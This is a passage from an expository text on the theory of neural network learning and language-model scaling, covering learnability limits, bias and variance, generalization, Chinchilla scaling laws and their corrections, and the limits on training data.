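Their argument starts from public-key encryption, in which Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can use the published method to encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each encrypted message, paired with its original, is an example of decryption. If Eve could learn efficiently from examples, she could learn to decrypt, and the cipher would be worthless. Yet decryption is a simple function, since Alice's computer carries it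 out quickly with the key.

So if such ciphers are secure, some simple functions are unlearnable in practice, however many examples the learner sees. Kearns and Valiant refined the ciphers to extend this result to quite modest classes of functions, including logical formulas and a simplified kind of neural network with a fixed number of layers. A fast learner for any of these classes would break the widely used RSA cipher, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin made similar assumptions about ciphers and extended the result to learners that can choose cases and ask for the answers.

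Like NP-hardness, these limits presumably apply to brains too. For example, nobody learns to read encrypted messages just by looking at many of them. But children learn to speak, see and reason, so those abilities must be learnable, at least for a learner that starts with whatever evolution gave the child.

### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on bias and variance

What a learner starts with was the subject of an influential critique from statisticians and neuroscientists. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, asked what happens if the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Its average squared error, beyond the noise in the data itself, splits exactly into two parts:

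error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions from different samples scatter around their average. A straight line fitted to a curved trend has high bias, because no straight line can match the curve, but little variance. A very flexible curve has little bias, because it can take any shape, but high variance, because it also fits the random noise in each sample.

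More data reduces the variance of a flexible model, but Geman and colleagues thought that hard problems in vision and speech would take "prohibitively large training sets". They added that "parallel architectures and fast hardware do not help here", because the problem is a lack of examples. They accepted that flexible methods worked on easier problems. At General Motors, one such method had found the causes of faulty engine castings among 80 variables with only 470 examples, and cut the scrap rate by over 75 percent. Geman and colleagues still concluded that learning complex tasks was essentially impossible unless people first designed the right biases into the machine.

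LeCun's digit reader partly supports them. It reused the same few parameters at every position in the image, so once it learned to detect a stroke in one corner, it could detect that stroke anywhere. This design, called convolution, is a bias of the kind they recommended, and it helps explain why 7,291 digits were enough to train the reader.

Later experiments showed that data can replace much of that design work. In 2020 researchers at Google tested an image network with very few built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, and better after training on about 300 million. Geman and colleagues were right that a network with less built-in structure needs more data, but they misjudged which amounts of data would remain impractical.

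### Why very large networks can be trained

The worst-case proofs and the statistical argument both made large networks look like a mistake. Together they implied that a network with more parameters would be harder to train and would need more examples before anyone could trust it.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that contradicted both expectations. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, or about 33 parameters per photograph. It learned all the training photographs and, without any of the usual precautions against memorizing, classified about 86 percent of new ones correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network learned all 50,000, and its accuracy on new photographs fell to 10 percent, which is chance.

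Gradient descent had found parameters that fitted every example, even when there was no pattern to find. This is consistent with NP-completeness because the hard cases involve networks with barely enough parameters to fit their examples, or too few. Extra parameters create a vast number of good solutions, just as there are many ways to pack a suitcase that is ten times too big, and it doesn't matter which one training finds.

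Extra parameters also make gradient descent less likely to get stuck. With two parameters, it can easily reach a point where every small change raises the error. With a billion, the error would have to rise in a billion directions at once, and there is usually some direction in which it still falls. By 2019 theorists had proved that gradient descent will fit any set of distinct examples if the network is wide enough, although the proofs assumed widths far greater than anyone uses.

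### Why they generalize

Zhang's experiment showed that the network could fit any labels, so a bound that depends only on what the network can express, like Baum and Haussler's, cannot explain its 86 percent accuracy on new photographs. The explanation has to involve the data and how training arrives at one of the many settings that fit it.

In the 1990s, theorists proved that a network whose parameters stay small can generalize from far fewer examples than it has parameters. In experiments around 2000, a network with 50 hidden units, fitted to a noisy curve, did hardly any worse than one with ten. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent. As a network grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit the training examples, and then falls again. Geman and colleagues had already described the first fall and the rise.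 Beyond the peak, many parameter settings fit the examples, and training tends to find those that produce smoother functions.

The counting argument can allow for this if it counts the bits needed to describe the rule a network actually learned, in a code fixed beforehand, instead of counting every rule the network could express. If a rule takes L bits and fits all m examples, its error on new cases is almost certainly below about 0.7 × L/m. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Random labels for 50,000 photographs contain about 166,000 bits, so a rule that reproduces them is at least about that long, and the bound is about 230 percent, which guarantees nothing. Real labels follow patterns that a shorter rule can capture.

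Several papers from 2025 build on this idea. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly set parameters are already heavily biased toward computing simple functions, which helps training find simple patterns. Marc Finzi and colleagues derived guarantees for language models based on how far a trained model can be compressed. They found that when data grows in step with parameters, larger models should have a smaller gap between their error on training text and their error on new text.

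Language models are also less puzzling than Zhang's network, because they usually have more training examples than parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and K2 on about 15.

These results explain why a large network that has fitted its data can be right about similar cases. They are much less useful for predicting how low the error will go or how many examples a particular skill will take. The guarantees also cover only new cases from the same source as the training data, so they don't apply to situations unlike anything in it.

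### The structure of natural problems

In the same 1988 report in which he predicted trouble for large networks, Minsky explained well why the worst-case proofs might not matter. Claude Shannon had proved that almost all functions of many on-off inputs need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Just seven inputs allow 2^128 functions, most of which are random tables with no shorter description. Minsky observed that engineers rarely encounter such functions. The ones that make sense to people "seem always to be composed in simple ways, from simpler functions", and theories that count all functions equally fail to account for them.

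Parity itself is composed in this way. A person given 36 inputs can go through them one at a time, keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even, and each step is trivial. In 2025 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn parity in a single update if training includes these intermediate results. If training gives only the final answers, gradient methods need a very large number of steps. Tesauro and Janssens had measured how much training a network needs to learn parity all at once.

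But a function built from simple parts can still be hard to learn. Decryption is a series of simple steps, yet examples of encrypted messages and their originals do not reveal those steps. David Danhofer and colleagues argued in 2025 that deep networks succeed because they exploit functions built from parts that each depend on only a few inputs. They listed as an open question when training can find those parts.

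The most durable part of the early case concerns learners that assume very little. A learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers needs an example near every input it might meet. If examples a tenth of the range apart are close enough, one dimension takes 10 examples, two take 100, and ten take 10 billion. LeCun's digits were images of 16 by 16 pixels, so they had 256 dimensions and would have taken 10^256 examples. In d dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^d, however fast the computer is.

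Natural data has far fewer independent dimensions than its format allows, because most arrangements of pixels look like static. Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated in 2021 that photographs in the ImageNet collection, usually stored as about 150,000 numbers each, vary in only 26 to 43 independent ways. Even with 26, halving the distance between neighboring photographs would take 67 million times as many photographs. Networks improve much faster than that, so they must be using more structure than similarity alone. Nobody can yet calculate how much structure a task has from its description, so researchers train increasingly large networks on more data and measure how quickly the error falls.

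## Scaling laws and how returns are measured

A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each one predicts text it has not seen before, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to networks too expensive to train as an experiment.

### Fitting the curve

Scaling laws for language models describe the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than an average English word. The penalty at that point is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 50 percent, the penalty is 0.69. If it was 10 percent, the penalty is 2.3. The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text, so a model that always gave the right token a one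 in seven chance would have a loss of 1.95.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that the loss fell as a power law in parameters, text and compute. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5 percent, and halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters. These returns were poor but steady over many orders of magnitude, so a company could use small training runs to estimate how well a large one would perform. Kaplan's group also advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and several later models followed this advice.

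Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned it. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of sizes within each. Models that were too small lacked capacity and models that were too large saw too little text, so the losses at each budget formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size. They also fitted all the results with one formula:

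L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which scaling cannot remove. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The formula helps show that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was much too large for its data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. DeepMind used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60 percent. Developers adopted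 Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan to how Kaplan's group scheduled the size of training steps. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that the part of the schedule Hoffmann's group suspected made little difference. It traced part of the disagreement to the warm-up, an initial stretch of deliberately small steps, which was too long for the smallest models.

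The 2022 formula also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. The formula that best fit those results was noticeably different from DeepMind's.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
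| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a (size exponent) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b (data exponent) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 49 times |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula worse. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins of error as narrow as the paper's would have required some 600,000 training runs. The practical advice still holds, since the corrected formula agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind actually used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the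 advice also holds despite uncertainty about the models' parameter counts, for which the possible values differ by up to 15.2 percent.

### The price of halving the reducible loss

At the best split between size and data, the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion, so halving their sum means halving each of them. With the 2022 constants, the calculation runs as follows:

1. To halve A/N^0.34, multiply the parameters by 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7.
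2. To halve B/D^0.28, multiply the tokens by 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9.
3. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it grows by 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91 times.

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) derives the general rule that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), here −0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss. The table below starts from Chinchilla's compute and shows three successive halvings of the reducible loss.

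| Compute (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Best data (tokens) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10^23 | 32 billion | 3 trillion | 0.24 | 1.93 |
| 5.4×10^25 | 250 billion | 36 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 4.9×10^27 | 1.9 trillion | 430 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 4.5×10^29 | 15 trillion | 5,100 trillion | 0.03 | 1.72 |

The third row requires about ten times the compute of Grok 4 and 27 times the text that Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Whether that much text exists is a separate question. With the corrected constants, the same two halvings take about 2,400 times the compute instead of 8,300.

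Careful forecasts of loss have done well over moderate increases in compute. *Meta Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a set of training runs that used 81 small models, none above 3×10^20 FLOP, to predict seven larger ones with up to 333 times as much compute. The Delphi team's own forecast missed the loss by 0.018 on average. A standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the same small runs missed by 0.149, more than the gap between the first two rows of the table. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula did worse as the compute gap grew.

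Part of the problem is that the formula treats size and data as independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) showed that increasing both together helps more than the formula's separate terms imply. They raised the sum of the two terms to an extra power, k, which they fitted. This change cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. On the largest runs in their own data, it cut the error from about 5 percent to 0.7 percent.

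Even a better formula leaves predictions far beyond the data uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every curve that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended those curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by factors of 14 to 146. The small runs alone therefore give little basis for choosing between a forecast that progress will take little compute and one that it will take a very large amount.

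Companies also have reasons to depart from the best split between parameters and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### The irreducible loss

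Kaplan's formula had no term like E, so it wrongly implied that a large enough model with enough data would predict text perfectly. If a news story reports a lottery draw, nobody can predict the numbers from the words before them, and even the best possible model would have a loss of 2.3 for each random digit. Most sentences are unpredictable to a lesser degree, because the writer could have chosen another word. Hoffmann and colleagues identified E with this unpredictability, the entropy of natural text.

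E is a true lower bound on the loss, but nobody has observed it. Researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve to infinite size and data. The gap between the two estimates above, 1.69 and 1.82, is more than half the reducible loss that the 2022 formula gives at Chinchilla's compute. The bound also depends on the kind of text, how developers divide it into tokens, and how much preceding text the model can use.

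A model whose loss is close to E would predict text about as well as anything could. This places no obvious limit on the model's ability, because human intelligence evidently doesn't require a loss anywhere near E. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at guessing the next token, and the people did worse than even small models.

Reaching E might require abilities beyond any person's. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in 2023 that the internet includes the results sections of scientific papers. The researchers only had to run the experiment and report the outcome, while a model must anticipate the outcome to predict the passage well. Similarly, a person can make a list of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes together, but a model that sees each number first has to factor it. The number fully determines its factors, so they add nothing to E,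 which includes only the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the preceding text.

### Why the curve is a power law

One leading explanation is that predicting text requires a vast number of separate skills and facts, a few of them constantly and most of them rarely. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns these in order of how often they are useful. Larger networks can learn more of them, but each addition helps with a smaller share of the text. If the frequency with which they are useful falls as a power law, so does the remaining loss. With a size exponent of 0.34, for example, a network would have to learn 7.7 times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. The prediction held in artificial tasks, and the team found tentative support for it in language models.

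Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the effect of data through the distance between words. Words close together are strongly related, and words farther apart less so. A weak relationship is invisible in a small sample because chance patterns drown it out, so a model trained on more text can make use of words farther back. Two measurable properties of a language then fix the exponent:

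- The strength of the relationship between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, above its minimum, falls as n^(−γ) when the model can use n earlier tokens.

Chance patterns shrink in proportion to 1/√P, where P is the number of training tokens. The distance over which a model can detect relationships therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)), and the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for a collection of simple stories, which gives a loss exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. In both cases, models they trained from scratch improved at about the predicted rate, with no constants adjusted to fit. However, the tests were small, and the models used only a few dozen earlier tokens, while leading models can take in more than 100,000.

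An older explanation of scaling laws, similar to the argument about nearby examples, is that data occupies a space with a limited number of dimensions, which a network fills in ever more finely. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether this applies to text, which consists of separate tokens that don't lie in any obvious continuous space. Its experiments on random walks also produced power-law scaling from data with no power law built in, so an uneven distribution of skills cannot be the only cause.

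Whether the exponents are permanent depends on what explains them. Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility that a dataset's statistics fundamentally limit how fast language models learn from it. One reason they give for doubt is that convolutional networks learned faster than transformers on an artificial language with a similar structure, so a different design might have a better exponent on real text too.

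### From loss to ability

Users care about what a model can do, which its loss predicts only loosely. The 2022 formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 3 percent below Gopher's, but Chinchilla got about a fifth fewer MMLU questions wrong. Michaud and colleagues' account suggests why abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A single skill, such as carrying digits in addition, may appear at a particular model size but affect so little of the training text that the average loss barely changes.

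A model's ability is harder to forecast from compute than its loss is. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a common two-stage forecasting method on grade-school mathematics problems. The method first predicts how well a larger model will predict the text of the written solutions, then converts that into the percentage of problems the model will solve. The conversion was accurate, but small errors in the first stage caused large errors in the final forecast. In one version of the test, the method forecast almost no correct answers and was 16 to 24 percentage points too low.

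### Small gains over many steps

Many useful tasks consist of a long series of steps, and a model may have to get all of them right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case where a model gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task. The model then completes t steps with probability p^t, and its chance of success falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, and about 690 at 99.9 percent.

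On this assumption, a graph of accuracy per step can make progress appear to be ending while the length of tasks a model can complete is growing exponentially. To have a 50 percent chance of completing tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50, 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 percent, respectively. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 points for the first doubling to 2 for the last.

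Sinha and colleagues then tested models in practice by giving each one a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Although nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, the larger ones stayed accurate for substantially more turns. But within 15 turns, even the best of these models, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

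That is much worse than a constant 99 percent accuracy would give, because the models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later, and this affected larger models just as much. Versions that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem.

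In a final experiment, the researchers gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest sum each could do with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even very large models completed no more than about six steps. Among reasoning models of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If every step were equally reliable, Gemini's accuracy per step would be 99.81 percent and GPT-5's 99.99 percent, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would account for tasks 18 times as long.

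This is good evidence that a short test can hide large differences, but adding numbers from a list is far simpler than real work. Real tasks can often be completed in several ways, and a model that detects its mistakes can recover from them. The formula also supports a pessimistic argument. If some flaw permanently held a model's accuracy at 99.9 percent per step, and the model couldn't correct itself, it would have an even chance of completing a task of about 690 steps and a lower chance on anything longer.

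Even with compounding, longer tasks require much more compute. To double the length of the tasks it can complete, a model must roughly halve its error rate per step. If that rate fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the 2022 formula, each doubling would take about 90 times the compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, task length would then grow by only 28 percent a year. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. More pretraining compute can explain only a small part of that growth unless errors on such tasks fall much faster than the loss.

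### Two warnings of a wall

In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that the cost of improvement was becoming unsustainable. In theory, dividing the error by k should take at least k^4 times the compute. When they compared results from more than a thousand papers, they found that the figure for image recognition was closer to k^9, so halving the error took over 500 times the compute. They estimated that training a system with a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, the standard test, would cost $100 billion.

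On their curve, the method keeps improving without a cap, but at a price nobody would pay. This is a limit of supply, and they said that researchers would need more efficient methods. Nobody spent $100 billion on an image classifier, and by 2022 the best published error rate was about 9 percent. By then the target of 5 percent also looked doubtful. Another group had estimated that about 6 percent of the test's labels were wrong, so a system with a 5 percent error rate would have to reproduce some of those mistakes.

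In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) makes the stronger claim that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI, and writes that "the mathematics proves" the wall exists. He plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens near 95 percent. He treats a score of 90 percent as a stand-in for human-level AI. On his curve, reaching that score takes 10^25 FLOP, and another five points take 5.6 times as much.

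A model's test scores can level off even while its ability rises steadily. Suppose ability rises by one unit every year, and each unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7, as in a standard model of exam scores. A score of 50 percent would rise to 73, 88, 95 and then 98 percent, so the yearly gain would shrink from 23 points to 3. An S-shaped curve can reasonably describe such scores, but its top is flat because a percentage score cannot exceed 100.

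The data also did not determine where the curve flattens, because Shukla anchored it to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Anthropic has not published Claude's training compute, and Meta's figures for Llama imply about six times the compute he assigned to it. He also treated the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the effect of compute, but it describes the effect of parameters alone. The exponent for compute in that paper is 0.154.

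Returns look better when his own scores are converted to error rates. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves the mistakes, and in a job of ten equally hard steps, it would raise the chance of a flawless result from 35 to 60 percent. If 5.6 times the compute really halved the mistakes, returns would be far better than for images, where Thompson found that it took a 500-fold increase. But the fit is too weak to support this optimistic reading either. To learn whether ability is leveling off, researchers need tasks that leading models still mostly fail. The best models in Shukla's chart already scored nearly 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, which left little room to show further gains.

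## The supply of training data

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies a hard limit on how far the loss can fall if the supply of text stops growing. If developers never had more than 300 trillion tokens, the formula's data term would never drop below about 0.04, and the loss would stay above about 1.73 even for an infinitely large model.

AI developers can buy more chips far more easily than they can buy more text. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold yearly growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year. The argument that data will limit AI progress rests on this mismatch. How serious the mismatch is depends on when the text runs out and how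 well anything else can replace it.

### How much text there is

The best-known forecast comes from researchers at Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would be using all of it by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028. By then other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They had also found that training on the same text several times did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

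The newer estimate starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and four bytes a token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of this text was good enough to use, and that repeating the usable text in training could increase its effective size up to fivefold. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

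Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and had reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. On that trend, a single training run would need the whole stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, and would use about 5×10^28 FLOP. Developers who train small models on extra text would reach that point sooner.

The 2022 forecast failed because developers found much more usable text than it allowed for. The 2024 forecast still looks reasonable. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 2.4 times the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier, although older models had generated some of Alibaba's text. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 in July 2025, used about a hundredth of the compute at which text would run out under the forecast. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise a hundredfold in just under three years,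 which again points to 2028.

Others think the text has already run out. Yang Hongxia of Hong Kong Polytechnic University told a conference in September 2026 that no publicly crawlable internet data remained, according to 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), a Chinese news report. She said this was why people had stopped discussing scaling laws, and that the laws had not failed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the stock of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and wrote that training sets were already close to it. Epoch AI gave the same figure in 2022, so much of the disagreement is probably about how good text has to be to count.

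More text is held privately. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using all of it would violate users' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is even less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

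### Training on the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to find out how many times text can be repeated before it stops helping. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens, repeated four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

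"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" fits a formula in which each repeat of the data is worth a little less than the one before. If a developer has U tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, the training is worth as much as training on U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15)) tokens of fresh text.

| Passes through the same text | Worth, in multiples of the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
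| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of fresh text. The gains from repetition fade quickly after about 16 passes, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that they end at 40. Muennighoff's group also found that adding computer code to scarce text could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks that involve only ordinary language.

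Later experiments showed that the formula overestimates the value of repeated data, because under it extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff's group had left out most of the runs in which the loss went back up. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training text and predicts new text less well. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per token. They then used each formula to choose a model size and number of passes for the same 500 million tokens and the same compute, and trained both models. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a loss of 2.96. Theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, for a loss of 2.88.

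*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of the value of repeated data. In its main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and after about ten when small models trained on a lot of text. The best number of passes over a fixed collection of text fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

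Chai and Xiong also calculated the best use of a fixed 500 million tokens. The loss was lowest for a model with 164 million parameters after about five passes. Beyond that point, extra compute made the model worse, whether it went into more parameters or more passes. This is the kind of hard cap the data argument predicts, but it applies to one way of training.

### Using compute to replace text

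Kim and colleagues asked what a developer with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens should do. With standard training they reached the same cap, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They exceeded the cap by changing two things.

The first was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step to discourage memorizing. They found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, the loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated floor of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model. They then tried ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 with unlimited models of unlimited size, and that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The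 5.17 figure depends on extrapolation, but an ensemble of five models that were actually trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, already matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the researchers had one generate text and trained a single small model on that text and the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over a single model of the same size. The method also worked on a more practical task, adding mathematical ability to a model from Meta. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while a single model trained in the original way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent.

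In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

All these experiments were tiny. Kim's group trained on up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2, and expects the gain to persist at larger scales. Even if it does, replacing text with compute is practical for now only with very small datasets. Q Labs used 180 parameters for every token, and at that ratio each pass through 15 trillion tokens would take about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

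### Text generated by models

Language models can also write their own training text in large quantities. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

Training on model-generated data risks model collapse, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made widely known. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain rare word, and a model generates a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none contains the word. In that case, if the successor trains on nothing else, it never learns the word, and neither does any model after it. Rare things disappear first, errors build up, and after enough generations the output becomes repetitive or incoherent.

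Model collapse happens when generated text replaces human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model writing a new collection for the next. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

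A simplified mathematical model shows why. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total in round n, and it adds error in proportion to 1/n². The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The experiments used language models with at most 125 million parameters. In a similar test with images, the error still rose slowly.

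*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of AI-generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The web has presumably contained a larger share than that for several years, yet models trained on it have kept getting better. Either developers filter out most of the generated data, or the proof's assumptions do not match how they train their models.

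Avoiding collapse does not by itself improve a model, but generated text can help a model learn more from existing human text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rephrase each web page 32 times, which had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much original text. Joining the versions into one long document, or inserting explanations into the original, raised that figure to as much as 1.80. None of these methods can add a fact that is missing from both the original text and the model generating the new text.

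The table below converts these gains into time, on the assumption that the need for text grows 2.2-fold a year.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Growth in demand it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, joined or expanded (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 1.8 times | 9 months |
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 3.7 times | 20 months |
| Ensemble of five models (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 3.75 times | 20 months |
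| Large ensemble (Q Labs) | 10 times | 34 months |

Some of these gains overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate their combined effect. Each is also a one-time improvement, while the need for text keeps growing. To keep up indefinitely, researchers would have to more than double the value they get from each token every year.

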